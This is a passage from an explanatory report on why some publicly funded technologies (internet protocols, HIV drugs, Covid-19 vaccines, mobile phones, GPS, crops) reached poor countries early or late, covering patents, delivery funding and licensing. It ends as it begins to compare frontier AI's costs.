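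This private investment relied on earlier public choices and on public money, which had paid for the shared protocols and the first large network. Left to themselves, companies mostly built closed services. In the early 1990s CompuServe, Prodigy and America Online each had their own members and content, and they opened up to the internet as it grew. No single company had much reason to pay for a protocol that would help its competitors equally. But private firms paid for most of the internet's expansion. Public agencies would have struggled to match what those firms spent on connecting homes, and TCP/IP would have reached far fewer people if the NSF had kept its network for researchers.

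### Who is online

The ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76 percent of the world's population, use the internet in 2026, up from 6.1 billion in 2025 (ITU, 2026). About 2 billion are still offline.

| | High-income countries | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| People using the internet | 93% | 32% |
| People aged 10 and over who own a mobile phone | over 95% | 57% |
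| People covered by a 5G signal | 86% | 4% |
| Monthly mobile data per subscription | 20 GB | 3.4 GB |

At least 1.7 billion of the 2 billion people offline could in principle connect where they live. About 97 percent of the world's population is within range of a 3G or faster network, and only around 250 million people are not. Many people who are offline cannot afford to connect. In the least developed countries a basic mobile data plan costs 6.1 percent of average income, compared with a global median of 1.2 percent, and poorer families pay a larger share of their income. Others lack a phone or the skills to use the internet. Women are less likely than men to be online (74 percent against 79), and rural people are less likely than city dwellers (63 percent against 82).

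The protocols are free, but these people lack the other things needed to use them, which neither CERN nor the IETF could supply. The gap in intensity of use that Comin and Mestieri measured also appears here. Even people online in poor countries get less from the internet, since 3.4 GB a month does not allow much video.

### Where the profits went

The internet's protocols are free to use, but the profits from building on them are spread unevenly. In 2024 Alphabet, which owns Google, made a profit of about $100 billion, and Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, made about $62 billion, according to their annual results. Both earn most of their money from advertising on services that reach users over these protocols.

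The number of possible connections between pairs of users helps to explain this. A social network also becomes more useful as more people join, but its owner decides who may connect to it. Email runs on open protocols, so someone with an account at one company can write to someone at any other. Someone who leaves Facebook cannot message friends there from a rival service, so a new service has to persuade whole groups of friends to move together. This made it hard to compete with a large social network, even though anyone could start one on the internet.

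Google's advantage comes instead from its size. Indexing the web costs a great deal, but answering one more search costs little, so the largest search engine can spread its fixed cost over the most users. Google also signed contracts to be the default search engine on phones and browsers, and paid $26.3 billion under them in 2021. In August 2024 an American federal judge ruled that it had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, partly through these contracts.

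Users can gain a lot even when companies make large profits. The combined profit of Alphabet and Meta in 2024 was less than $30 for each person online, and many people would pay far more than that to keep search, maps and messaging. This is consistent with Nordhaus's estimate, though people who are offline get very little of the gain.

CERN came to see a related risk in its own licences, because a licence that lets people do anything with the software also lets them close off what they build from it. It now usually prefers copyleft licences, such as the GNU licence that Berners-Lee had first considered. Copyleft would have done little to limit Google or Facebook, however. The usual copyleft licence requires companies to share their changes only if they distribute the software, and running it on their own servers does not count as distribution. Their most valuable assets, such as their data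 and their users' connections to each other, are not part of the licensed software anyway.

The Plant Treaty is more direct, requiring breeders who use the shared seed and then restrict others' use of what they breed to pay into a common fund. People who build on the internet's protocols owe no comparable payment. Google began as a research project at Stanford University with NSF support. Stanford owned the patent on its method of ranking pages, licensed it to the company in return for shares, and sold them in 2005 for about $336 million, while the NSF had no shares.

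## Why did HIV drugs and Covid-19 vaccines reach poor countries late?

Public money paid for much of the research behind HIV drugs and Covid-19 vaccines, as it had for the internet's protocols. But companies held the rights to most of the finished products, and the countries that could pay most got them first. HIV treatment became widely available in poor countries about ten years after it did in rich ones. The gap for Covid-19 vaccines was only a year or two, but a large share of the deaths from the disease occurred in that time.

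### HIV treatment in 2000

HIV gradually destroys the immune system, and without treatment nearly everyone who has it dies. In 1996 doctors learned that a combination of antiretroviral drugs could make it manageable. *Driving a decade of change* ('t Hoen, Berger and colleagues, 2011) reports that in 2000 the drugs cost $10,000 to $15,000 per patient per year, and only one in a thousand people with HIV in Africa was getting them. 't Hoen and her co-authors worked for organisations that campaigned for cheaper medicines, so they tell the story from one side.

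Some HIV drugs came from universities. Yale researchers developed stavudine, and the university licensed its patent to the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb. A generic version (a copy by another manufacturer) cost one thirty-fourth of the brand price, but the patent kept it out of South Africa. Yale renegotiated the licence in 2001, after students and researchers protested.

Price was an obstacle, but many donors also doubted that poor countries could manage lifelong HIV treatment. Brazil showed that it was possible through a national programme that gave people antiretrovirals and relied on cheap copies of drugs that had no Brazilian patent. At one point, though, three patented drugs out of 17 took up 75 percent of the programme's drug budget.

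### How the price fell below $100

Until 2005, Indian law did not allow patents on medicines themselves, so Indian firms could copy drugs patented elsewhere. They could also combine three drugs in one pill, even when three different companies held the patents in rich countries. In early 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla publicly offered a three-drug combination for $350 a year, when the lowest price brand companies had announced for the same drugs was about $1,000.

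The law on exporting and importing copies of patented medicines was less clear. TRIPS, a trade agreement, required most countries to grant 20-year patents on medicines. In 1998, 41 drug companies and their trade body sued South Africa over a law meant to make medicines cheaper, and they dropped the case in April 2001 after a worldwide outcry. That November, trade ministers meeting in Doha declared that governments should interpret TRIPS in a way that protects public health. The declaration confirmed that a government could issue a compulsory licence, which lets someone other than the patent owner make a product in return for a payment. Rich countries had long issued these licences themselves. Canada granted 613 for medicines between 1969 and 1992.

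Even $350 a year was far more than most African governments could spend on a patient. Most of the outside money came from the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which began work in 2002, and PEPFAR, the American programme that President George W. Bush announced in 2003. PEPFAR bought mainly brand-name drugs at first, but generics rose from 15 percent of its purchases in 2005 to 89 percent in 2008, saving it an estimated $323 million over four years.

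In *A lifeline to treatment*, Waning, Diedrichsen and Moon (2010) examined 17,646 donor-funded purchases by 115 countries. The number of Indian firms selling antiretrovirals to these countries rose from four in 2003 to ten in 2008, and the median price of the most common combination fell from $414 to $74. In 2008, brand companies' discounted prices for the same drugs were 4.5 to 7.7 times as high. Indian firms supplied 87 percent of the volume that year.

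| Year | Price of a common combination, per person per year | People on treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $10,000–15,000 | one in a thousand Africans with HIV |
| 2001–02 | $350 (Cipla's offer) | about 300,000 in developing countries, of 6 million who needed it |
| 2008 | $74 | more than 4 million in developing countries had started since 2002 |
| 2015 | about $100 (newer drugs) | about 15 million worldwide |
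| 2024 | under $45 (newer drugs) | 31.6 million worldwide |

*Medicines and vaccines for the world's poorest* reports the WHO's estimate of 300,000. The 2015 figure comes from *The 90 90 90 strategy to end the HIV Pandemic by 2030*, and the 2024 figure comes from UNAIDS, the UN's HIV programme.

Waning and colleagues had no reliable data on patents, so they could not directly measure how much patents mattered. But prices stayed high where there was little generic competition. Brand companies still supplied 81 percent of protease inhibitors, the drugs that patients need when the first combination fails. Newer first-line combinations cost three to four times as much as the old one, though smaller sales volumes may explain part of the difference.

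In effect, HIV treatment became a cross-subsidy like the one in the hypothetical vaccine example. Patients, insurers and governments in rich countries covered the cost of developing the drugs, while poor countries paid close to the cost of making the pills. The brand companies lost little because hardly anyone in Africa had been buying at the old price, so the cheap copies probably did not need to be delayed until 2001.

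### Licences after India changed its law

India began granting patents on medicines in 2005, so its manufacturers could no longer freely copy new drugs. In response, Unitaid, an international agency that works to lower the price of medicines, founded the Medicines Patent Pool in 2010. The pool negotiates a licence with a patent owner and passes it on to several generic manufacturers, who compete with one another. The owner usually sets a list of countries where they may sell, and may collect a small royalty. One negotiation therefore covers many firms and countries, and manufacturers can combine drugs from different owners in one pill.

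The Medicines Patent Pool's best result is dolutegravir, now part of the standard HIV combination. ViiV Healthcare licensed it to the pool in 2014, less than a year after American regulators approved it. By 2017 generic firms had agreed to sell a three-drug pill containing it for about $75 per patient a year, and in 2023 the Global Fund got the price below $45. But patent owners choose whether to take part, and they often leave out middle-income countries where they hope to sell at higher prices.

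Licensing has sped up further with lenacapavir, an injection from the American company Gilead that prevents almost all HIV infections and lasts six months. Gilead charges more than $28,000 a year for it in the United States. In October 2024, before any regulator had approved it for prevention, Gilead gave six generic manufacturers royalty-free licences to supply 120 mostly low- and lower-middle-income countries. It licensed them directly instead of going through the pool. The licences did not cover Brazil, Argentina, Mexico or Peru, although Gilead had tested the drug there.

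Two of the generic manufacturers have agreed to charge about $40 a year for lenacapavir from 2027. The first generic doses reached Zambia in November 2026, a year after Gilead's product arrived in the region, according to the Global Fund's *First Deliveries of Generic Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention Arrive in Countries* (2026). Uganda was next, and Zimbabwe was due to follow in early 2027. Unitaid's *Generic lenacapavir set to expand access to HIV prevention in Zambia* (2026) reports that demand had far exceeded what Gilead supplied.

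Funding to deliver these drugs is shrinking. In January 2025 the United States froze most foreign aid, which interrupted PEPFAR's work, and it later dismantled USAID, which had run much of PEPFAR. UNAIDS estimated that permanently ending American-funded HIV services without replacing them would cause about 4 million extra deaths by 2029. The Global Fund asked donors for $18 billion for its next three years, but they had pledged about $11.3 billion by the end of its November 2025 summit. Lenacapavir for 2 million people would cost $80 million a year at the generic price, so the drug is no longer the main expense. Clinics also need nurses, and they need HIV tests because people must test negative before each injection.

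### Who got Covid-19 vaccines first

Governments took on much of the financial risk of developing Covid-19 vaccines. The United States put more than $10 billion into its vaccine programme in 2020 and paid for most of the development of Moderna's vaccine, which government scientists had helped to design. Germany gave BioNTech, Pfizer's partner, up to €375 million. Rich governments also signed advance purchase agreements, contracts that reserved doses before anyone knew whether a vaccine worked. By mid-November 2020, according to a study in the BMJ, countries had reserved 7.48 billion doses, 51 percent of them for high-income countries, which have 14 percent of the world's people.

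COVAX was supposed to keep Covid-19 vaccines from reaching poor countries late. WHO ran it with Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries, and CEPI, which funds vaccine development. Every country was to buy through one pool, which would order several candidate vaccines in case some failed. Richer members would pay for their own doses, and donors would pay for doses for 92 poorer members through an advance market commitment. COVAX would then send doses to all members in proportion to population until each had enough for 20 percent of its people.

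Rich countries undermined the plan by ordering directly from manufacturers, so COVAX, which had less money, ended up behind them in the queue. COVAX also relied heavily on a single supplier, the Serum Institute of India, which made the vaccine from Oxford University and AstraZeneca. When infections surged in India in March 2021, the Indian government stopped most exports, and shipments to COVAX did not resume until November. The European Union required companies to get permission to export vaccines, and Italy used the rule to block 250,000 doses bound for Australia. American contracts gave domestic manufacturers first claim on scarce supplies such as filters.

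COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered about 900 million. Many were donations that arrived at short notice and close to their expiry date. According to UNICEF, poorer countries turned down more than 100 million doses in December 2021 alone, mostly for that reason.

The table shows the share of people who had received at least one dose, in rounded figures based on Our World in Data.

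| Date | High-income countries | World | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | about half | 25% | 1% |
| January 2022 | about three quarters | 59% | 9% |
| January 2023 | about four fifths | 69% | 26% |
| January 2024 | about four fifths | 71% | 33% |

By 2022 there were enough doses for everyone, but vaccination coverage in low-income countries still rose slowly. Health services were short of staff and refrigerators, and many people had already had Covid-19 and saw little reason to be vaccinated. COVAX had delivered almost 2 billion doses when it closed at the end of 2023.

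*Save lives in the next pandemic* (Carlson, Becker and colleagues, 2024), a Nature comment backed by 290 scientists, attributes between 200,000 and 1.3 million deaths in low- and middle-income countries by the end of 2021 to richer countries' refusal to cooperate. The range comes from two modelling studies, which differ mostly because they assume different amounts of vaccine sharing. Both estimates depend on the receiving countries being able to use the extra doses quickly.

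### Why a patent waiver would not have been enough

In October 2020 India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization to suspend intellectual property rights on Covid-19 products. Rich countries opposed the request for months. The United States eventually backed a waiver for vaccines, but members did not agree on a measure until June 2022, when the vaccine shortage was over. That measure was much narrower and made it easier to override vaccine patents.

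The American government had meanwhile protected its own suppliers from patent claims. Knowledge Ecology International's *KEI comments on the implications of Access and Benefit Sharing (ABS) Commitments/Regimes* (2024) reports that, dozens of times in 2020 and 2021, the government used a standard contract clause that lets contractors use any American patent without the owner's permission.

Patents were probably not the main obstacle to new vaccine factories. Moderna promised in October 2020 not to enforce its Covid-19 patents during the pandemic, yet no other firm brought out a copy. A chemist can work out how to make most pills, but making an mRNA vaccine also takes know-how that patents do not fully describe, such as how to wrap fragile genetic material in tiny droplets of fat at an industrial scale. A patent waiver does not require a company to teach this know-how to others. Regulators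 also have to approve each manufacturer's process.

Where companies did teach other manufacturers, production grew quickly. AstraZeneca shared its process with the Serum Institute, which went on to make more than a billion doses. Pfizer and Merck licensed the patents, data and know-how for their Covid-19 pills through the Medicines Patent Pool. Knowledge Ecology International, which usually criticises drug companies, calls those licences useful.

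WHO tried to develop the missing know-how itself. In 2021 it set up an mRNA programme in South Africa, where the company Afrigen made its own laboratory version of Moderna's vaccine by early 2022, using published information and without Moderna's help. The programme then began training manufacturers in 15 countries. It could not produce an approved vaccine in time for the pandemic, but its partners may be better prepared for the next one.

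### Whether exclusivity produced the vaccines

Drug companies argue that the system that shared the vaccines so unequally also produced them in record time. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine that December. The previous record was about four years, for the mumps vaccine. The companies say they moved quickly because they expected to own a valuable product and had guaranteed buyers, and that weakening their rights would make them slower next time.

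There is strong evidence that guaranteed buyers helped. Their orders let companies build factories before they had trial results, as the March of Dimes' $9 million order had for Salk's vaccine, and the world produced about 11 billion Covid-19 vaccine doses by the end of 2021. But an advance order can work without exclusive rights. AstraZeneca promised to sell its vaccine without profit during the pandemic, and Britain authorised it only four weeks after Pfizer's.

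The better case for exclusivity is that it encouraged investment before 2020. Investors put billions of dollars into Moderna and BioNTech when neither had a product on the market, and they would have been less willing to do so without the prospect of exclusive sales. This justifies some reward, though not necessarily one as large as Pfizer's vaccine sales, which KEI puts at $37.8 billion in 2022 alone. Pfizer would have kept most of that revenue if it had held exclusive rights in rich countries and licensed the vaccine for poor ones.

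Rich governments may also have paid so much only because they expected to get the first doses. If so, requiring them to share from the start could have led to smaller orders and fewer factories. No one can test this directly, but the possibility is a reason to ask for a modest, fixed share of production rather than equal distribution from the first day.

### What the pandemic agreement provides

WHO's members took roughly that approach in the Pandemic Agreement, which they adopted in May 2025. Under the agreement, each participating manufacturer must offer WHO 20 percent of its vaccines, treatments and tests as it makes them during a pandemic (WHO, 2025). The manufacturer donates at least half of that share and sells the rest to WHO at affordable prices, and WHO distributes everything according to need. In return, manufacturers get access to samples and genetic sequences of dangerous viruses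 and bacteria, an exchange known as access and benefit-sharing.

By the end of June 2021, people worldwide had received about 3 billion doses of Covid-19 vaccine. A fifth of that is 600 million, while COVAX had delivered about 90 million. Reaching 600 million would have required every manufacturer to take part and their governments to allow the exports. The agreement only calls for emergency trade restrictions to be temporary and proportionate, so a government could still halt exports as India did.

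The parts about know-how are weaker. Countries must promote technology transfer "as mutually agreed", which leaves the decision with the companies. Negotiators settled this point last, according to the Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025). WHO's text also requires governments to adopt policies on access conditions for the research they fund, but lets each government choose the conditions, such as licences for manufacturers in developing countries.

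None of this is in force. Countries cannot sign the agreement until they finish an annex on how the exchange will work, and 60 of them must then ratify it. They missed their first deadline in May 2026 and now have until May 2027. African countries want states to keep control of their samples and data, with binding contracts for users from the start (Buder, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, 2026). The European Union prefers to build on existing databases, and fears that strict contracts would slow research and drive companies away. In November 2026 members repeated their commitment to finish on time (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). The United States, home to Pfizer and Moderna, left WHO in January 2026.

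An older system for influenza already uses such an exchange. In 2007 Indonesia refused to share samples of bird flu because companies used them to make vaccines that most countries never got. Under the framework that followed in 2011, 14 manufacturers have promised up to 10 percent of their pandemic vaccine, around 420 million doses. There has been no influenza pandemic since then, so these promises are untested. According to KEI, vaccine makers in the framework have preferred to give doses or money rather than know-how.

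Some critics reject the exchange of virus samples for medicines. Hampton, Eccleston-Turner and colleagues argue in *'Equity' in the Pandemic Treaty* that poor countries should receive medicines because they need them, not in return for samples. A country with no outbreak has no samples to trade. Hampton and colleagues want separate rules for sharing samples and for distributing medicines. Carlson and colleagues reply that patents obstruct open science more than benefit-sharing does, and that scientists could still share their data freely under the proposed system.

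The practical objection, which is harder to answer, is that a manufacturer can often get the same virus or sequence elsewhere, and nobody can reliably trace which sequence went into a product (Love 2026, *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, a briefing for KEI). Anyone could download the Covid-19 genome within weeks of the first reported cases. Pakistan's negotiators counter that being able to find a sequence somewhere is not the same as having timely and lawful access to it (Cullinan 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). That difference would matter to a company worried about legal trouble, but probably not to one racing to make a vaccine.

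Love would instead have governments impose the obligation when they authorise or buy a product, since no company can avoid that step. This would control manufacturers much more firmly. But the countries with the most valuable markets would have to enforce it, and in 2021 those countries were first in line for Covid-19 vaccines.

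## Which features of these arrangements made the difference?

Comparing HIV drugs and Covid-19 vaccines with the four technologies that spread widely can rule out some explanations of why some inventions reach poor countries sooner than others. The table also includes mobile phones, which most people in poor countries now own although nobody gave them away.

| | Polio vaccine | GPS | CGIAR crops | Internet protocols | HIV drugs | Covid-19 vaccines | Mobile phones |
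|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread to poor countries | Over 20 years late | Signal at once, wide use with smartphones | Early in Asia, decades later in Africa | Early, but only 32% of people are online | About 10 years late | 1–2 years late | Fast after 2000 |
| Who paid the fixed cost | American donors, then the Soviet state | US military | Foundations, then governments | US and European governments | Companies and public funders | Governments and investors | Companies |
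| Could an owner exclude users? | Hardly | Yes, but chose not to | Not at first; seed now comes under contract | Yes, but CERN gave up the right | Yes, except where no patent applied | Yes, through patents and know-how | Yes, by cutting off service |
| Marginal cost | Cents per oral dose | Zero | Low, since farmers can resow most seed | Almost zero | At most $74 a year by 2008 | A few dollars a dose | A handset, then cheap calls |
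| Suppliers | Several | One, now four | Many breeders and farmers | Thousands | One per drug, then ten Indian firms | A handful | Usually several per country |
| Who paid for delivery | Governments and donors | Users | Governments and farmers | Users | Donors and governments | Governments and donors | Users |
| Local adaptation | Mass campaigns in place of clinics | Little | Essential | Little | Three drugs in one pill | Little | Prepaid credit |
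| Owner's motive for openness | Donors had already paid | Fees would raise little and invite rivals | Food supply and Cold War politics | Wide adoption | Protest, and few sales to lose | Mostly stayed closed | Stayed closed |

### What separates early spread from late

Public funding for an invention was not enough to make it spread early. HIV drugs and Covid-19 vaccines reached poorer countries late even though public money paid for much of the research behind them, while mobile phones spread early with funding from companies.

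The conditions attached to the money mattered more. The US Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 confirmed that universities could patent inventions made with federal grants. It also gave the government "march-in" rights, which let it force the patent holder to license other firms. Issues in Science and Technology's *Innovation as a force for equity* (2026) reports that no agency has ever used them. Federal grants helped researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles develop the prostate cancer drug Xtandi, which costs American patients more than $129,000 a year, much more than it costs in other rich countries. The Defense Department, one of the funders, refused to use its march-in rights because the drug was widely available.

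Freedom to copy is not much more closely linked to early spread. No owner was withholding the polio vaccine by the early 1960s, but it took two more decades to reach most poor children. Mobile phones spread quickly even though phone companies cut off customers who don't pay. But restrictions on copying clearly mattered for HIV drugs, whose price collapsed once Indian firms sold copies.

*Resolving the patents paradox in the era of COVID-19 and climate change* (Bustamante, Oughton and colleagues, 2023) compares the polio and Covid-19 vaccines to test what patents do, and recommends waiving vaccine patents in a pandemic. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the unpatented polio vaccine took much longer to reach poor countries than the Covid-19 vaccines did. The paper's evidence on know-how is better. In 1955 Israel, then a developing country, sent the virologist Natan Goldblum to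 Salk's laboratory to learn his methods. By 1957 it had become the third country to make its own vaccine. Its polio cases fell from about 650 a year to 57, although cases also dropped that year in neighbouring countries that made no vaccine.

Marginal cost explains more of the difference. Serving one more user of GPS or the protocols costs nothing, so the owner only had to decide not to charge. For everything else, the price depended on how many suppliers competed. Competition from Indian copies lowered the price of HIV drugs, while COVAX ran short of doses because it relied heavily on one supplier.

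Funding for delivery best distinguishes the technologies whose benefits spread widely from those whose benefits did not. Polio vaccination rose steeply in the 1980s without any new vaccine, because governments and donors paid for health workers to reach infants. Cheap HIV drugs reached millions of people only once donors bought them, and a plentiful supply of Covid-19 vaccine did not quickly raise coverage in low-income countries. With GPS, the protocols and phones, users paid for delivery themselves when they bought a receiver, a computer or a handset. This made donors unnecessary, but the poorest people got access last.

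Local adaptation made the largest difference for crops, and weak adaptation is one reason Africa lagged behind Asia. The internet's protocols needed little adaptation, and people in each country could build services on them in their own languages.

### How mobile phones spread without being free

European engineers agreed on a common digital standard for mobile phones, GSM, and networks began to use it in 1991. Companies with patents on the standard licensed them for a fee, but many manufacturers could still make compatible phones. Competition between these manufacturers drove handset prices down.

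Mobile operators put up their first masts where customers had money, and those customers covered much of the fixed cost. An extra call on an existing mast cost very little to carry, so operators could then sell to poorer people at low prices. This resembles the cross-subsidy in the hypothetical vaccine example, except that richer buyers paid before poorer ones instead of at the same time. Prepaid credit also helped, because customers needed no bank account or contract and could buy a few minutes of calls from a street stall. Mobile subscriptions in sub-Saharan Africa rose from about 2 per 100 people in 2000 to about 45 in 2010.

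Competition between operators probably mattered too. In Ethiopia a state company held a monopoly until 2022, and the country had roughly 8 mobile subscriptions per 100 people in 2010. Neighbouring Kenya, where several companies competed, had about 60. Kenya was also richer, so competition can explain only part of the gap.

The same route would not have worked for vaccines or HIV drugs. A phone's buyer gets most of the benefit and can see it at once, but much of the benefit of a polio vaccine goes to other people's children. A poor family could save up for one handset, but few could pay for HIV drugs for life, even at $74 a year. The phone market also still leaves out many people in low-income countries, according to the ITU's ownership figures.

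### Why seven cases cannot settle it

With seven technologies and seven features to explain how they spread, many explanations fit the table equally well. The features also tend to occur together. GPS had military funding, one supplier, no marginal cost and no fee, so nobody can tell from GPS alone which of these mattered. Comin and Mestieri also found that newer technologies arrive faster, so phones and Covid-19 vaccines would probably have arrived sooner than the polio vaccine under any arrangement.

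Comparisons within one technology are more reliable, so the rise in polio vaccination during the 1980s is good evidence that delivery mattered.

Most of the cases are also successes. Few people write histories of technologies that an owner gave away and nobody used, but there are some. In the Eco-Patent Commons, companies pledged environmental patents for anyone to use free. Research cited by Bustamante and colleagues found that sharing the patents was not enough to get people to use them, because the commons lacked dedicated staff and money to promote it.

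### Experiments that changed one feature

Economists have studied several natural experiments, in which an outside event changed whether owners of some technologies could exclude others but left similar technologies unaffected. These studies measure follow-on innovation (later research and products that build on an existing invention), so they are only indirect evidence of how exclusion affects people in poor countries.

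During the race to sequence the human genome, the publicly funded Human Genome Project posted its results online within 24 hours for anyone to use. Celera, a private competitor, released its own draft in 2001. Anyone could view Celera's data, and academic researchers could use them free for non-commercial work, but nobody could redistribute them and commercial users had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, even though the public project was going to sequence the same genes again and make them free, which it had done by 2003.

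*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams 2010, published in a journal in 2013) compared the 1,682 genes that Celera had restricted with about 26,000 others. Celera's genes averaged 1.2 scientific publications between 2001 and 2009, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. About 3 percent of Celera's genes had led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4 percent of the others. Part of that gap arose because the public project had targeted genes of known medical importance first.

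To deal with this, Williams followed the same genes over time and found that research on them increased when Celera's restrictions ended. Williams also compared the 1,047 Celera genes that the public project sequenced again in 2002 with the 635 that it reached in 2003. Earlier scientific interest did not predict which genes came first, so the extra year of restriction was close to random. The two groups soon had similar numbers of new publications, but scientists still knew less about what the genes that had been restricted longer do. Overall, the restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 percent.

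Williams suggests that the difficulty of bargaining explains the loss. A company that develops a test before asking for a licence has already spent its money, so Celera could demand a large share of the profit. Knowing this, the company may never start. Agreeing on a licence beforehand would avoid the problem, but only 23 percent of licences in chemicals and pharmaceuticals are agreed that early. Publications fell even though academics could use the data for free, so mild or unclear conditions may also put people off, as Gopher's did.

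This doesn't prove that Celera did harm overall. After it entered the race, the public project moved its target completion date from 2005 to 2003, which may have brought much research forward. Williams suggests that a single payment for Celera's rights might have kept this benefit without the restrictions.

Gene patents, by contrast, had on average no important effect on follow-on innovation. *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019) linked the gene sequences in American patent applications to later research and commercial investment. Patented genes had looked more valuable even before they were patented, so comparing them with all other genes would be misleading. Sampat and Williams instead compared genes from successful applications with genes from rejected ones. They also used the fact that some patent examiners approve applications more readily than others,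 so whether a gene got a patent depended partly on chance. Both methods led to the same conclusion.

A third event opened up thousands of patents at once. In 1949 the American government sued to break up the Bell System, AT&T's telephone monopoly. The 1956 settlement left the company whole but required it to license its existing patents royalty-free. It had 7,820 of them, or 1.3 percent of all unexpired American patents. More than half were mainly useful outside telecommunications, because Bell's researchers had invented the transistor and done a great deal of military work.

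In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) matched 4,533 Bell patents with about 70,000 others of the same age, technical class and number of early citations. They then counted how often later patents cited each group, since a new patent must cite the earlier ones it builds on. Citations of the two groups followed the same trend until 1954. Over the first five years of free licensing, other companies' citations of Bell's patents rose by 17 percent. The increase was 32 percent among start-ups and individual inventors, but only about 6 percent among large, old companies.

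Bell had usually charged only 1 to 6 percent of the sale price, so the free licences saved most users little money. Small firms probably gained at least as much from not having to negotiate with a much larger company. In telecommunications equipment, though, innovation did not rise. Bell's local telephone companies still bought from Bell's own factories and refused to connect anyone else's telephones, so competitors with free licences had almost no customers.

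During the First World War, Congress confiscated German-owned patents, and from 1919 a foundation licensed 727 of the chemical ones to American firms. In *Compulsory Licensing*, Moser and Voena (2012) compared 336 narrow fields of chemistry in which firms took licences with about 6,900 in which they did not. American inventors later patented 20 to 25 percent more in the licensed fields. French inventors, who could not use the licences, showed no such increase. Firms chose which patents to license, so they may have picked fields that were about to grow anyway. But Moser and Voena got similar results when they used the number of patents that firms could have licensed, whether or not they did.

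But the full effect took eight or nine years, because the patents left out much of what a manufacturer needed to know. In a 1923 court case, a chemist trained at Yale and Columbia could not make a gout drug by following the confiscated patents. The German firm BASF had kept critical details of the Haber-Bosch process for making ammonia out of its patent application, and American firms took nearly a decade to reproduce it. Licences that the chemical company Du Pont held itself had about four times as much effect on its later inventions as licences held by others, which suggests that firms learned mostly by making the product.

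Baten, Bianchi and Moser found that compulsory licensing after the same confiscation was associated with a 28 percent increase in invention in Germany, although opponents say that such licensing discourages the inventors who lose control of their work.

### Why the results differ

These studies examined different kinds of exclusion. Celera controlled the data itself, whereas a gene patent makes the sequence public, so scientists could read it and many probably carried on without asking the owner. This is the most likely reason Celera's contracts slowed research and gene patents, on average, did not.

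Averages also hide large differences between patents. Watzinger and colleagues cite a study in which citations to patents rose by 50 percent after courts struck them down. These patents were important enough for a rival to go to court over, so they had probably blocked more work than most. Some gene patents may have done serious harm even though the typical one did not.

The other differences come from what the patent owners kept after their patents became free to use. Bell still controlled the customers for telephone equipment, and German chemists had the know-how.

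Williams (2017), in *How Do Patents Affect Research Investments?*, distinguishes three effects of patents. Publishing an invention can help other researchers, protection can attract investment in new technologies, and existing patents can hinder later work. The natural experiments mostly measure the third effect. They freed existing inventions once, so they provide little evidence about what would happen if governments did this routinely and investors came to expect it.

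Opening a technology probably matters more to people who need the existing product than to people inventing the next one. Opening technologies has mostly increased later invention by between zero and 30 percent, whereas the price of HIV drugs fell by more than 99 percent.

### Ranking the features

The cases and the experiments together support a rough ranking of how much each feature helped people in poor countries:

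1. Money for delivery. Users paid when they could, and governments or donors had to pay when they couldn't.
2. Complements, local adaptation and know-how. These explain much of the gap between Asian and African farmers, and the long delay in American chemistry.
3. A price close to marginal cost. Competing suppliers usually achieved this, and for GPS and the protocols a decision not to charge was enough.
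4. Freedom to use and copy. It often made a low price possible, but did little for people who lacked the first two.
5. Public or charitable money for the invention itself. It helped mainly because funders who had already paid could afford to give the result away.

This order is a judgement, and the middle of the list is less certain than the ends. The order also depends on the technology. Freedom to use would come first for GPS and the internet's protocols, because copying cost almost nothing and early users already had, or could buy, the equipment and skills. Openness was enough only under those conditions. For vaccines, crops and HIV drugs, somebody also had to pay for delivery or adaptation, and often both.

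Money can make up for a lack of openness. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to phase out gases that destroy the ozone layer, companies kept their patents on the replacements. A fund that member countries set up in 1991 paid the licence fees and provided technical help to developing countries. Bustamante and colleagues put the investment in this fund at more than $3.9 billion, and they credit the treaty's success to its binding deadlines as well as the fund.

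### Why owners opened their technologies

Owners usually shared a technology when doing so served their interests or cost them little. Donors had already paid for Salk's vaccine, and CERN's member governments had paid for the web. The United States kept GPS free partly to discourage rivals, and Gilead licensed lenacapavir for countries where it expected to earn little.

Bell accepted free licensing to avoid being broken up. In 1954 it proposed to settle the lawsuit by licensing all its patents at reasonable royalties. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell's laboratories, lobbied for the company to stay whole. Investors apparently approved of the settlement, since AT&T's shares had outperformed the market by about 11 percent by the time the terms became known. Bell lost little by licensing its patents in other fields, because the settlement also barred it from any business other than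 telecommunications.

Toyota had more to lose when it offered about 24,000 patents on electric and hybrid vehicles royalty-free in April 2019, because around 50 companies were paying to use them. Bustamante and colleagues point out that a larger market for electric vehicles would make batteries cheaper for Toyota too, and would encourage more charging stations. Other makers' sales rose sharply from April 2020, a year after the offer, which is about how long it takes to expand a car factory. But nobody outside Toyota knows which companies used the patents, and Europe also tightened its limits on car emissions in 2020.

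Protest mattered as well as self-interest. It moved Yale and the companies that had sued South Africa over HIV drugs, though probably partly because refusing would have hurt their reputations. Owners who shared a technology still tended to keep the part worth most to them. Bell kept its hold on telephone equipment, and Toyota charged for the technical help that made its free patents easier to use.

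## How does frontier AI differ from the earlier technologies?

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, and copying the file costs almost nothing. Running the model costs more, because every answer takes time on a scarce chip and uses electricity. The model is non-rival, like the formula in the vaccine example, while each answer is rival, like a dose. Frontier AI is therefore closer to HIV drugs than to GPS or the internet's protocols. Unlike a drug, it serves many purposes, and its owner can see what people do with it.

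### The fixed cost

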